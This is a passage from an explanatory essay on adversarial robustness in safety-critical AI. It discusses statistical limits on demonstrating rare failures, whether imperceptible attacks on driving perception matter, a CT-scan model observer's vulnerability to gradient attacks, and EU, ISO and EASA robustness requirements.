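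Injuries are more than a hundred times as common as deaths, so a fleet can gather evidence about them much sooner. Aviation has no similarly quick way to gather evidence about its worst failures. Under European and US guidance for airliners, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only at a rate of about one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

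The bound also assumes that future trials resemble past ones. That assumption is weaker with new software or in a new city, and it fails when there is an attacker. Ordinary driving would never have produced the worst one-step pattern for the earlier linear classifier, but someone with the classifier's weights can compute it directly.

### Would an attacker bother?

Justin Gilmer and colleagues doubted that imperceptible changes matter much for security. In their 2018 paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker has to make a change too small to see, and found no convincing one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway because wind can blow them down.

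The closed-loop results mostly support them. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, a simulated sound attack that blurred every frame reduced Transfuser's score to 0.1 and Interfuser's to 1.5, lower than any of the small perturbations did. The small perturbations also require access to the images inside the car, and an attacker with that much access may have simpler options.

Others reply that worst-case tests are useful even if nobody attacks. Random testing finds rare failures slowly, whereas a search can find one in seconds and show engineers where the model is fragile. Gilmer also helped to establish the link, described earlier, between the nearest error and errors in Gaussian noise. The rover study uses perturbations this way, to find failures before the robot encounters them. This reply is sound but limited, because a search doesn't show how likely the failure is in ordinary use. The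 failure may represent many everyday failures, or it may depend on a pattern that no camera will ever record.

Accident reports so far describe errors that occurred without an attacker. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. No public investigation seems to have attributed a crash to a deliberately computed perturbation. This is weak evidence of safety, because investigators could detect such a perturbation only if they had saved the exact sensor data and knew what to look for. Talluri also found no field studies of such incidents among the sources in a review of robustness testing.

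### A hospital scanner

In medical imaging, reliability is the more natural concern. Lowering the radiation dose makes a CT scan safer for the patient but noisier, so hospitals look for the lowest dose at which a doctor can still see the relevant details. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that helps with this choice. The network receives scans of a plastic test object containing faint cylinders, predicts on a four-point scale how sure a human viewer would be that a cylinder is there, and marks its position.

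The fast gradient sign method changed the network's rating in up to 75% of cases, using perturbations people could not see. It moved the marked position far enough to count as an error in about 25% of cases with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded in 52% of cases on the rating and 55% on the position.

Adversarial training cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack to 7% when the training covered only the rating, and to 13% when it also covered the position. It did not measurably reduce the network's agreement with human viewers, whereas most robust photograph classifiers lose accuracy on clean images. The network's much narrower task may explain the difference. After the training, larger perturbations from the fast gradient sign method still changed the rating in about 60% of cases.

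No patient was involved, and even a one-point shift on the scale counted as a success, so the 75% is not a rate of wrong diagnoses. The plausible harm is indirect. A network that overestimates how visible faint objects are could lead a hospital to choose a dose too low for doctors to see them, and one that underestimates their visibility could expose patients to unnecessary radiation.

### What the rules require

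Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It lists backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, and adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. The requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

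Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. But the Commission has to take Article 15's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so which standard applies to a missed pedestrian depends on whether somebody caused the miss deliberately. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components in vehicles, including how to derive safety requirements for them and collect the supporting evidence.

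The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in general. Balli and colleagues quote the 2021 overview's definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", and point out that nobody can test that. They prefer a definition that names the permitted changes and the tolerated loss of performance. The part published in 2023 is closer to this, because it describes how to use formal methods, such as the proofs in the previous section, over a range of inputs that the user specifies.

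EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks applicants in its 2024 guidance on machine learning to show that a trained model is stable under small input changes and robust in adverse conditions. The guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside people, not ones that fly the aircraft alone.

None of these documents states how large a perturbation a system has to withstand, so a manufacturer has to choose and justify the size it uses to test a detector, whether that is one step or 8/255. The closest figure is in the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which suggest an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming that limit from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death.
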